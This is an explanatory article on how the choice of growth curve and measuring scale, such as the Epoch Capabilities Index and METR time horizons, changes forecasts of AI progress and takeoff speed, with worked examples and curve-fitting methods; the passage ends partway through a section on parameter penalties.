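# How the choice of growth curve shapes conclusions about the speed of AI progress

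## Growth curves, AI trends and takeoff speed

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from a growth curve. A forecaster collects measurements of some quantity over past years, such as the computation used to train a model or the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. The forecaster then fits a curve to the measurements and extends it into future years. Demographers have long done this for population, and engineers for the number of transistors on a chip (Moore's law). AI researchers use it to estimate when systems will match human experts and how quickly they will move beyond that level.

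A forecaster has to choose a type of curve before fitting it to data. A straight line, an exponential and several steeper or flatter curves can all fit the same few years of data fairly well, yet give dates for future advances that differ by years. Much of the dispute over how fast AI will advance results from that choice.

### Fitting a trend and extending it

A trend's functional form is the type of equation used to describe it, such as linear, exponential or hyperbolic. Each form has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, such as the starting level and slope of a straight line. Fitting means finding the parameter values that bring the curve closest to the data, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the data points. Extrapolating means using the fitted curve to estimate values at dates that have no data yet. The data constrain the parameters,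 but the trend may not keep the same form outside the fitted range.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a small real example. In January 2026 the best model on the software tests run by METR, a research non-profit, was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a human engineer around five hours. That task length had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing the same exponential implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster and guessed 24 hours. Within weeks METR put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, judged her forecast much too conservative. However, the 95% confidence interval on the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to be consistent with almost any growth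 curve.

### The quantities that forecasters fit

Some of the quantities are inputs to AI development, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, doubling every six months. This growth comes from better chips, which provide about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from larger budgets, which grow about 2.5 times a year.

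Methods improve as well. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three a year, and some newer estimates for modern models are nearer six. Researchers express such a gain as a multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes the gain as f(C) when a new method using compute C/f(C) performs as well as an old method using compute C. A gain of 10 means that the new method needs a tenth of the computation. The gain is a function of C because the same innovation may give a larger gain in a large training run than in a small one.

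Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. It measures how much computation a developer using old methods would need to match today's results. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 by 2.5 by 3 to get 11.25, which they round down to about tenfold growth a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise puts the growth of effective compute from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text, at over tenfold a year. The concept is a simplification because a single number hides two effects. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that relies on effective compute, acknowledges that an innovation might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two in a tiny model and ten in an enormous one, and that better methods may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they extend the frontier.

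Researchers use benchmarks to measure what the models can do, since none of the above does this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the percentage solved. A percentage cannot exceed 100, so a benchmark tracks progress for a few years at best before the leading models all score near the top and a harder test replaces it. Scores on the two tests are not comparable.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets round this by stitching many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*. The technique comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

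expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. A model needs about 13 extra ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, a statistical procedure can estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Anthropic computes its own internal version, the AECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses capability scores over time to forecast and to look for sudden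 accelerations.

An ECI of 150 means little to an outsider. METR's alternative is a scale in units that anybody understands, human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The procedure, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it, begins with 228 software tasks. Engineers attempt each one against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. (For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate.) Each AI then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the task length, m:

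log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log2(m)

The left side is zero when p is one half, so the 50% time horizon is m = 2^(a/b). For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the horizon is about four minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI can work unattended, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are tidy, self-contained jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all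 economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

Release dates are not used to estimate either scale. Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability relates to date, and Nguyen and Fithian stress that the exponential rise in METR's chart is an entirely empirical finding. Analysts choose a growth curve only afterward, when they fit a trend to the estimates.

### Takeoff speed

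Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability in AI research to far beyond it. AI systems that can do AI research might speed up the development of their own successors. Governments and companies would have time to react to each stage if this transition took decades, but mostly would not if it took months.

Writers define the start and end of takeoff differently. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) counts from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counts from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily do all of them, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence). He treats the step from AGI to superintelligence separately, and his best guess in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*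 is that it would take less than a year unless humanity chooses to go slower. Paul Christiano's definition, as quoted in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise.

Under every definition, takeoff speed concerns the period between two events that have not happened, so no measurements from that period exist. To estimate its length from trend data, one has to extend a curve past both events and calculate the time between them.

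### Five growth curves

The curves differ most visibly in their doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double, and in their shape on a logarithmic plot. On such a plot, equal vertical distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The steepness of a line shows the proportional growth rate.

A linear trend, x = x0 + bt, adds the same amount b in every period. Doubling from a level x takes x/b periods, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. On a logarithmic plot, the trend starts steep and flattens.

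An exponential trend multiplies by the same factor in every period:

x = x0 · 2^(t/d)

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, d. It follows the equation dx/dt = kx, where k = 0.693/d, so the quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size. It appears as a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis.

Only an exponential curve has a constant doubling time. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) concludes that nobody should use the term for any other curve, and gives the example of a hyperbola whose doubling time is 540 years in the year 1000 and only 40 years in 2000. That rule is too strict. A single doubling time for the whole of such a trend would mislead, but a series of dated doubling times is about the easiest way to see a trend speeding up. The philosopher Toby Ord uses them this way in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*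 (2026), where he treats a doubling time that shrinks towards zero as a useful mark of superexponential growth.

Growth is superexponential when its proportional rate keeps rising, so that doubling times shrink and the line on a logarithmic plot bends upward. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* shows this pattern in world population from year 0 to 1970. Many different curves are superexponential, and they can look alike for years and then behave completely differently.

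Take double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of the quantity itself grows exponentially (give or take a constant). Suppose that a quantity starts out doubling every d months and that its growth rate doubles every T months. The number of doublings it has gone through after t months is

N = T / (0.693·d) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

and the quantity is x = x0 · 2^N. Its doubling time halves every T months. That makes for ferocious growth, but the doubling time never actually reaches zero, and the quantity is finite at every date. On a logarithmic plot the curve bends upward without ever becoming vertical.

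Hyperbolic growth has the form

x = C / (t* − t)^q

and here each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the previous one took. Ord recounts a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips that they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on. All of those intervals together add up to four years. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span, and at its end, the date t*, the equation goes to infinity. This is a finite-time singularity. It is a property of the equation and not a prediction that anything infinite will happen; Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it will, and takes the usual view to be that the model stops matching reality some time before t*. On a logarithmic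 plot the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line at t*.

With q = 1, as in Solomonoff's example, the time left until t* is always twice the current doubling time. The hyperbola with doubling times of 540 and 40 years therefore goes to infinity in 2080, whichever figure is used to calculate the date. Even a world economy on such a curve would undergo a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because it would complete a four-year doubling four years before t*, and its first one-year doubling would begin two years later.

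People often treat "superexponential" and "hyperbolic" as the same thing, which Ord traces to a modelling habit. Economists like to write dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the level of the technology and r expresses the returns to further progress. The solution is exponential when r equals 1 and hyperbolic for any r above 1. This equation leaves out the curves in between, but others produce them. Replacing A^r with A·log(A), for example, gives a double exponential, which has no singularity. Some superexponential curves are slower still. A quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, follows roughly e^(0.05t²). That curve eventually outgrows every exponential but falls behind every double exponential, and it never reaches infinity in finite time. A forecaster who finds that doubling times are shrinking therefore knows that the trend is superexponential,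 but not whether the fitted equation should contain a singularity.

A logistic curve bends the other way. It starts out nearly exponential, slows down and levels off at a ceiling K:

x = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

At the inflection point, t0, the quantity is at half its ceiling and its monthly increase is at its largest. It cannot double again after that. On a logarithmic plot, the curve starts as a straight line and gradually flattens. The formulas for the ECI and the time horizon use the same S-shape, but to relate success rate to difficulty rather than to describe change over time. In a finite world, most growth presumably levels off like this, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn even hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before any singularity.

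A logistic curve's ceiling is hard to estimate early. METR notes that the left half of the curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. For that reason, it does not fit a logistic to its time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped model to METR's data in February and forecast a plateau in the near future. The plateau had not arrived by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

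### One starting point, several curves

An example with round numbers shows how much the choice of curve matters. Suppose that the best model has a time horizon of 1 hour, currently doubling every 4 months. This is close to the real pace: METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, and Kinniment and colleagues report about 3.6 months. The example uses thresholds of 167 hours (a month of full-time work), 2,000 hours (a working year) and 250,000 hours (125 working years). These are only illustrative, but the 167-hour threshold can represent an early milestone, and the time from there to 250,000 hours can represent the length of a takeoff.

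Going from 1 hour to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, getting to 2,000 hours takes 11, and getting to 250,000 hours takes 17.9. The growth curve determines how many months those doublings take.

With a constant doubling time, the time to each threshold is the number of doublings multiplied by 4 months. For a double exponential, let the growth rate double every 24 months. The formula above becomes N = 8.66 × (2^(t/24) − 1), which can be solved for t at each threshold. For a hyperbola, let each doubling take 10% less time than the last, so they take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24. The first n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months, which approaches 40 as n grows, so the singularity falls at month 40. A straight line keeps the exponential's initial slope of about 0.17 hours a month.

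| Curve | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | 250,000 hours | From 167 to 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 80 years | 960 years | 120,000 years | 120,000 years |
| Constant doubling time | 29.5 months | 44 months | 72 months | 42 months |
| Growth rate doubles every 24 months | 21 months | 28 months | 39 months | 18 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 22 months | 27 months | 34 months | 12 months |

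The straight line can be ruled out because the trend has been doubling for years. The other three curves are harder to tell apart. One year after the start, the horizon is 8 hours with a constant doubling time, 12 hours with the double exponential and about 10 hours with the hyperbola. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 would easily contain all three values. By month 36, the horizons are about 500 hours, 58,000 hours and 3.8 million hours, respectively.

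Replacing the constant doubling time with either superexponential curve brings the 167-hour mark forward by about eight months, roughly a quarter of the wait. The two superexponential curves put that date within about a week of each other. The time from 167 to 250,000 hours falls much more sharply, from 42 months to 18 with the double exponential and 12 with the hyperbola. The choice of curve therefore affects takeoff speed more than the date of the first milestone, because the early doublings happen at close to the pace forecasters have just measured, while the pace of the later ones depends almost entirely on the equation.

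Forecasts that agree on the first date can therefore still differ widely on what follows. If growth is a plain exponential but the true doubling time is 3 months instead of 4, the horizon passes 167 hours after about 22 months, as it does on the superexponential curves, but takes another 32 months to reach 250,000 hours. Three forecasters could thus agree on the date of the first milestone and expect a takeoff of 32, 18 or 12 months. A fourth, who believes in a logistic curve with a ceiling at 1,000 hours, would expect the horizon to reach 167 hours in month 30 or 31, only slightly later than on the exponential with a 4-month doubling time. That forecaster would expect the horizon never to reach 2,000 hours.

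Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two questions in the same way. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was already speeding up AI research. Davidson took the findings as strong evidence that full automation of that research would come sooner than he had thought. He changed his view only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, because shortages of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

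## How the measuring scale changes the shape of a trend

To plot AI progress as a growth curve, someone must first decide how to express a machine's abilities as a number. Two reasonable scales can give differently shaped curves for the same machines over the same years, so a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" is incomplete without a stated scale.

### Chess on three scales

Chess programs have Elo ratings, as human players do. The gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game, with a draw counting as half a win:

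odds that A beats B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating)/400)

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 120 points means 2 to 1 odds of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model, a general method for ranking things by comparing them in pairs, instead gives each player a strength, and the odds are the ratio of the two strengths. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of this strength, with constants chosen to match an earlier chess rating system.

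AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018 and treats its progress as a straight line in Elo. The largest departure was a jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary progress. On a computer-chess forum, Banks, in *Progress over the last 18 years*, put the gain since 2006 at 950 points. If it came at an even pace, the same progress looks like this on three scales:

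| Years after 2006 | Elo gain | Strength, as a multiple of 2006 | Expected score against the 2006 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 317 | 6 | 86% |
| 12 | 633 | 38 | 97.5% |
| 18 | 950 | 237 | 99.6% |

Elo rises linearly, while strength rises exponentially, doubling every 2.3 years. The expected score follows the upper half of a logistic curve, so someone who looked only at the expected score might conclude that chess programs had almost stopped improving by year 12. Ord complains that some papers single out chess as a domain where AI improves only linearly, when they could equally have reported exponential improvement.

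### Why a straight index goes with an exponential horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon differ in much the same way as Elo and strength. Solving the ECI formula for the odds of success gives log(score/(1 − score)) = s(C − D). METR's formula, rewritten with the 50% horizon h, is

log(p/(1 − p)) = b·(log2(h) − log2(m))

The two equations have the same form, with log2(h) in place of capability C and log2(m), the logarithm of the task's length, in place of difficulty D. If the two methods measure roughly the same ability, the ECI should track the logarithm of the horizon, and a linear rise in the ECI should appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

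*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts a capability score C into a horizon h, in minutes, with the formula h = exp(3.69C − 4.58), which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so by this formula the horizon doubled about every four months. The published index uses larger units, and Epoch AI estimated at launch that 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. Since September 2024 the leading models have gained 14 points a year. At 5 points per doubling, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's figure of 131 days.

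The ECI has no natural zero or unit. Its formula is an item response model, a type of model used in testing, and its predicted scores depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does halving them all and doubling the slopes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore fixes the scale by assigning WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.8 or 2.0, depending on the release, a difference of a third or more. On the published scale, the scores are 150 and 130, a difference of 15%. Percentage growth and doubling times are therefore meaningless for the ECI. The only features of a trend that don't depend on the units are whether it is straight and whether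 its slope changes.

Even the trend's straightness depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, with only its position and steepness adjusted. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, in the sense that going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but that spacing comes from the assumed curve. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would still determine the order of the models but not how far apart they are.

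A METR researcher, commenting in a personal capacity, attributes the exponential growth in horizons to two things. Task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the share of tasks that the best models solve has risen at a roughly steady rate. If a test has equally many tasks in each of 16 successive doublings of length, each doubling holds about 6% of the tasks, so the horizon doubles with about every 6 points of extra score. METR's choice of a logistic curve for each model's success rates does not create the exponential, since a crude straight-line fit also gives horizons that grow exponentially.

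If METR had spaced its task lengths evenly by the hour, the raw score would have changed shape, because most of the tasks would have been long and early models would have failed nearly all of them. A model that could manage eight-hour tasks would still have had a horizon of about eight hours, so the choice of task lengths does not mean that METR created the exponential trend in horizons.

### Failure rates and horizons

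A time horizon can also grow hyperbolically while the underlying improvement is perfectly steady. Suppose that an AI agent has a fixed chance f of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, counted in human working time. It survives t hours with probability (1 − f)^t, and its 50% horizon is the t at which this equals one half. Now let the failure rate start at 10% and fall by 2 percentage points a year:

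| Year | Failure rate per hour | 50% horizon | Doublings above one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.6 hours | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8% | 8.3 hours | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6% | 11.2 hours | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4% | 17 hours | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 34 hours | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0% | infinite | infinite |

When the failure rate f is small, the horizon is close to 0.693/f. If f falls in a straight line and reaches zero at date t*, the horizon therefore follows a hyperbola of the form C/(t* − t), which becomes infinite at t*. If f halved every year instead, the horizon would double every year and never become infinite.

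Two forecasters who have only the first two rows, and who both fit a straight line to them, will reach very different forecasts for year 5 if one plots failure rates and the other plots the logarithms of the horizons. The first will predict an infinite horizon, and the second will predict a horizon of 21 hours.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a fixed failure rate as an explanation of METR's results. If a task is a chain of steps with the same chance of failure at each, and any failure is final, success falls exponentially with task length. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it for 80% success and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes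 at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, came reasonably close to the predicted third.

The model also explains why horizons for reliable and unreliable performance grow at about the same pace in METR's data, a puzzle Ududec raises in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*. METR's original paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. If the hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far) is constant throughout a task, halving it doubles both horizons.

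In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is exp(−(t/s)^k). The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is lower. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans. The models' k had hardly changed over the years, so the horizons still grow in parallel, but the estimates for high reliability change greatly. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes if k is 1 and under 40 seconds if k is 0.6, a gap of about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, so Ord regards estimates of 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

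It is also doubtful whether any single agent's hazard really falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a set of tasks with constant but different hazards can produce the same curves. If half of the tasks have a failure rate of 2% an hour and the other half 30%, the average failure rate is 16% in the first hour but only about 3% in the tenth, because by then nearly all the remaining attempts are on the easier tasks. When Zhao simulated data with constant hazards, the fitted k was 0.53. Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate the two explanations. In METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task end the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent, which points to large differences between tasks.

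Controlled experiments give mixed support to the simple chain of steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success fell geometrically with the number of steps across 10,664 runs, as a constant hazard predicts, but the rate of decline depended on the kind of task almost as much as on the model. Zhao, however, found that models did worse on the same opening steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. The hazard per hour therefore depends on the length of the whole task.

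The singularity also occurs with a Weibull curve. If the hazard falls linearly to zero, the horizon is C/(t* − t)^(1/k), which becomes infinite at date t*. For k = 0.6, the exponent is about 1.7 instead of 1, but t* stays the same.

### Singularities that a change of scale can remove

The last column of the failure-rate table is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon. It rises from 2.7 to 5.1 over four years and then, like the horizon, goes to infinity in the fifth. Ord makes the general point that the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line and the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, so whether growth counts as superexponential can depend only on whether we plot a measure or its logarithm. A singularity remains after taking logarithms, because if a quantity passes every finite level before t*, so does its logarithm, and so does the logarithm of that. Ord calls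 two measures "similar" when either one growing without bound implies that the other does too, so a singularity in one is a singularity in both.

The result fails when one of the measures has a ceiling. In the failure-rate example, success on a one-hour task rises from 90% to 98% and then to 100%, with no dramatic change in year 5. Ord makes the same point with mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, which would go from 10 hours to 50 hours to infinity.

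Ord borrows two terms from physics: a coordinate singularity comes from the measure, and an essential singularity belongs to the thing being measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contained both. It took decades to establish that the singularity at the event horizon was only a product of the coordinates he had used, while the one at the center remained in any coordinates. A singularity in a hyperbolic time horizon trend could well be a coordinate singularity. Even a real singularity in effective compute might leave AI worse than people at work whose quality can't be checked automatically, since much recent progress came from training on problems with checkable answers.

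### Whether an infinite time horizon makes sense

Some forecasters argue that the time horizon must eventually become infinite. In an appendix, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that an AGI able to do every task that human experts can do would not start to fail at any task length. Its horizon would therefore be infinite, even if its capabilities were limited. An exponential trend gives a finite horizon at every date, so if such an AGI ever arrives, the trend must have become superexponential before then.

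This argument is valid, but it is weak evidence about dates. If we assume that AGI will arrive, we can deduce that the curve must bend, but not when the bend will start or how sharp it will be. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) calls the argument good and adds that there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be. Forecasts are very sensitive to this. When *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* changed one setting in a published forecasting model so that successive doublings no longer got easier, the predicted date of superintelligence moved from July 2034 to some time after 2045.

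Whether humans have an infinite time horizon depends on how the horizon is defined. Human experts succeeded about half the time on METR's 90-minute tasks and a little over 20% of the time on its 12-hour tasks. An AI that matched them would have a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes, which current models passed long ago. Humans have an infinite horizon only if we count the tasks that some human eventually completes and ignore the failed attempts. The horizon also depends on the success threshold. An AI that always succeeded on 51% of tasks of every length and always failed on the rest would have an infinite 50% horizon and no 80% horizon.

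Other forecasters rely on intuition about skills. Moving from one-hour to ten-hour projects seems to require new abilities, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, while somebody who can run a one-year project probably has most of the skills a ten-year project needs. Later doublings should then come faster. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* accepts that this may happen once AI can do week-long tasks. But it notes that horizons on METR's tidy tasks are much longer than those in real work, so the measured horizon might be several months by then. It also suggests the effect could be limited to AI research, where few projects last more than a year. At very long horizons, the measure becomes vague. METR has no tasks that involve working with other people, and cannot say whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year job alone or with regular feedback from a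 manager.

### Whether any scale is natural

A skeptic can go further and argue that no scale for AI capability is more natural than another, so arguments about the shape of progress are meaningless. This is partly right. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have added more capability than the whole earlier history of computing. Hardly anybody believes this, yet it follows from treating exponential growth in the horizon as equal growth in capability. Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or anything in between. Part of that range reflects the choice of scale rather than uncertainty about the machines.

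The objection applies less to dates than to the shapes of trends. The month in which a model first completes a given task is the same on every scale, and so is the time between two such events, which is what takeoff speed refers to. The scale affects forecasts of those dates only because forecasters tend to extend straight lines, and a line that is straight on one scale curves on another.

The usual reply to the skeptic is that a scale is justified if it predicts something people care about. METR defends time horizons this way, saying that their direct link to real-world outcomes makes their absolute values meaningful. The obvious outcome to test is labor saved. Suppose, purely for illustration, that equal amounts of paid work fall into each doubling of task length from one minute to 2,000 hours. That range covers 17 doublings, so each time the horizon doubled, AI could do another 6% of the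 work. If the horizon grew exponentially, labor saved would grow linearly, and the ECI would be the better guide.

By the same arithmetic, a one-hour horizon should already have put about a third of all work within reach of AI. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) raised this problem when the best models had reached roughly an hour on METR's tasks and far less automation than that was visible. The horizon covers one kind of work, at a success rate too low for most employers, so without much more information it is a poor predictor of labor saved.

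The ECI has passed a narrower test. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses the relationship between capability and demand to estimate how quickly demand for an unchanged AI model falls as the frontier advances. The rate is 2.27 log points a year with the paper's own capability index and 2.34 with the ECI. Either figure means that demand falls roughly tenfold each year, other things being equal. In this model, equal steps on the index correspond to equal percentage changes in demand, so steady gains in ECI correspond to exponential changes in demand. But the two indices have a correlation of 0.95, so the similar estimates mainly show that the choice of benchmarks makes little difference. Testing whether the scale is spaced correctly would require stretching or compressing the index and checking whether it then predicted demand better or worse.

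## Methods for choosing between curves

Even after a forecaster has chosen a scale, several curves will usually fit the data. To choose between them, the forecaster has to decide which data points to use, how to measure the distance between curve and data, how heavily to penalize extra parameters, and how to test predictions. Any of these decisions can change which curve the forecaster selects.

### Which data points to use

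Studies of technology often use only record-setters, the machines that beat everything before them. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) does this for six measures of storage, bandwidth and computing speed, because a series of records is well defined even when data on lesser machines is missing. But a record is more likely than an ordinary result to be inflated by a lucky measurement. A lucky score also excludes later models that are better but measured slightly lower.

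The length of the data series also affects which curve seems to fit. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves that don't hold up over longer periods. It measures long-run progress by the records of a whole field rather than those of a single company or product generation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared the same data in four ways to check whether such choices affected its results. The first version used record-setting models, and the second used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day. The fourth drew straight lines between records, so that a burst of frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

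### Raw errors and proportional errors

Least squares can be applied to the quantity itself or to its logarithm. For data points x at dates t and a curve f(t), the two sums to minimize are

raw error = Σ (x − f(t))²

log error = Σ (log x − log f(t))²

Suppose that ten successive models have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes, and that a curve misses each of them by 20%. The error is 0.2 minutes for the first model and about 102 minutes for the last. After squaring, the last model contributes about three quarters of the total error and the last three contribute 98%. A curve fitted by minimizing the squared error in minutes will therefore depend almost entirely on those three models. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% miss counts equally for all ten.

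Curves are usually better fitted to the logarithms of time horizons, since the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. An uncertainty interval many hours wide, like the one around Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, would make no sense for a model with a horizon of only a few minutes. Even on a logarithmic scale, the newest models have the widest intervals, and their data points are the most useful for telling an exponential from a steeper curve. An analyst can give uncertain points less weight by dividing each squared error by the variance of that point's measurement. Epoch AI weights all points equally in its comparison.

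A mistake on LessWrong, a discussion forum about AI and reasoning, shows how much this choice can matter. In 2025, soon after METR measured GPT-5, a user posted an analysis in which a hyperbola fitted METR's time horizons with much less error than an exponential did. The user shifted towards expecting AI progress sooner. But the user's code had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the two on raw error. This comparison favoured the hyperbola, because it was the only curve fitted to the raw horizons.

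A commenter spotted this in the published code and refitted the exponential with the same procedure as the hyperbola. Its total error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, compared with 0.141 for a hyperbola with exponent 2. When the commenter fitted both curves to the logarithms instead, the exponential's advantage was much larger. The original author agreed and added a correction at the top of the post. But the exponential was not clearly the best of the curves the commenter tried. A double exponential looked almost identical to it and had a very similar error, and an S-shaped curve had a lower error but more parameters.

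### Penalties for extra parameters

A curve with more parameters can always fit at least as well as a simpler curve that it contains as a special case. A parabola, for example, can copy any straight line by setting its squared term to zero. Comparing errors alone would therefore always favor the parabola. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for each parameter. The two most common scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

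AIC = n·ln(E/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(E/n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of fitted parameters and E is the sum of squared errors. A lower score is better. These versions assume independent, normally distributed errors. In general, the first term is −2 times the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Scores are comparable only between curves fitted to the same data on the same scale, so an AIC from raw horizons can't be compared with one from their logarithms.

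With 15 data points, which is typical for record-setting AI models, a third parameter adds 2 to the AIC penalty and ln(15) = 2.71 to the BIC penalty. The extra parameter must therefore cut the squared error E by about 12% to lower the AIC (e^(−2/15) = 0.88) and by about 17% to lower the BIC (e^(−2.71/15) = 0.83).

AIC and BIC both set a low bar for adding a parameter. If the true trend is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, random scatter in 15 points will make a squared term pass BIC about 15% of the time and AIC about 21% of the time. Trying several kinds of curve makes such a false positive more likely. A version of AIC corrected for small samples, AICc, adds 2k(k+1)/(n − k − 1) to the score, where n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters. If k includes the size of the noise, then for 15 points the squared term must reduce the sum of squared residuals by about 22%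 to pass.

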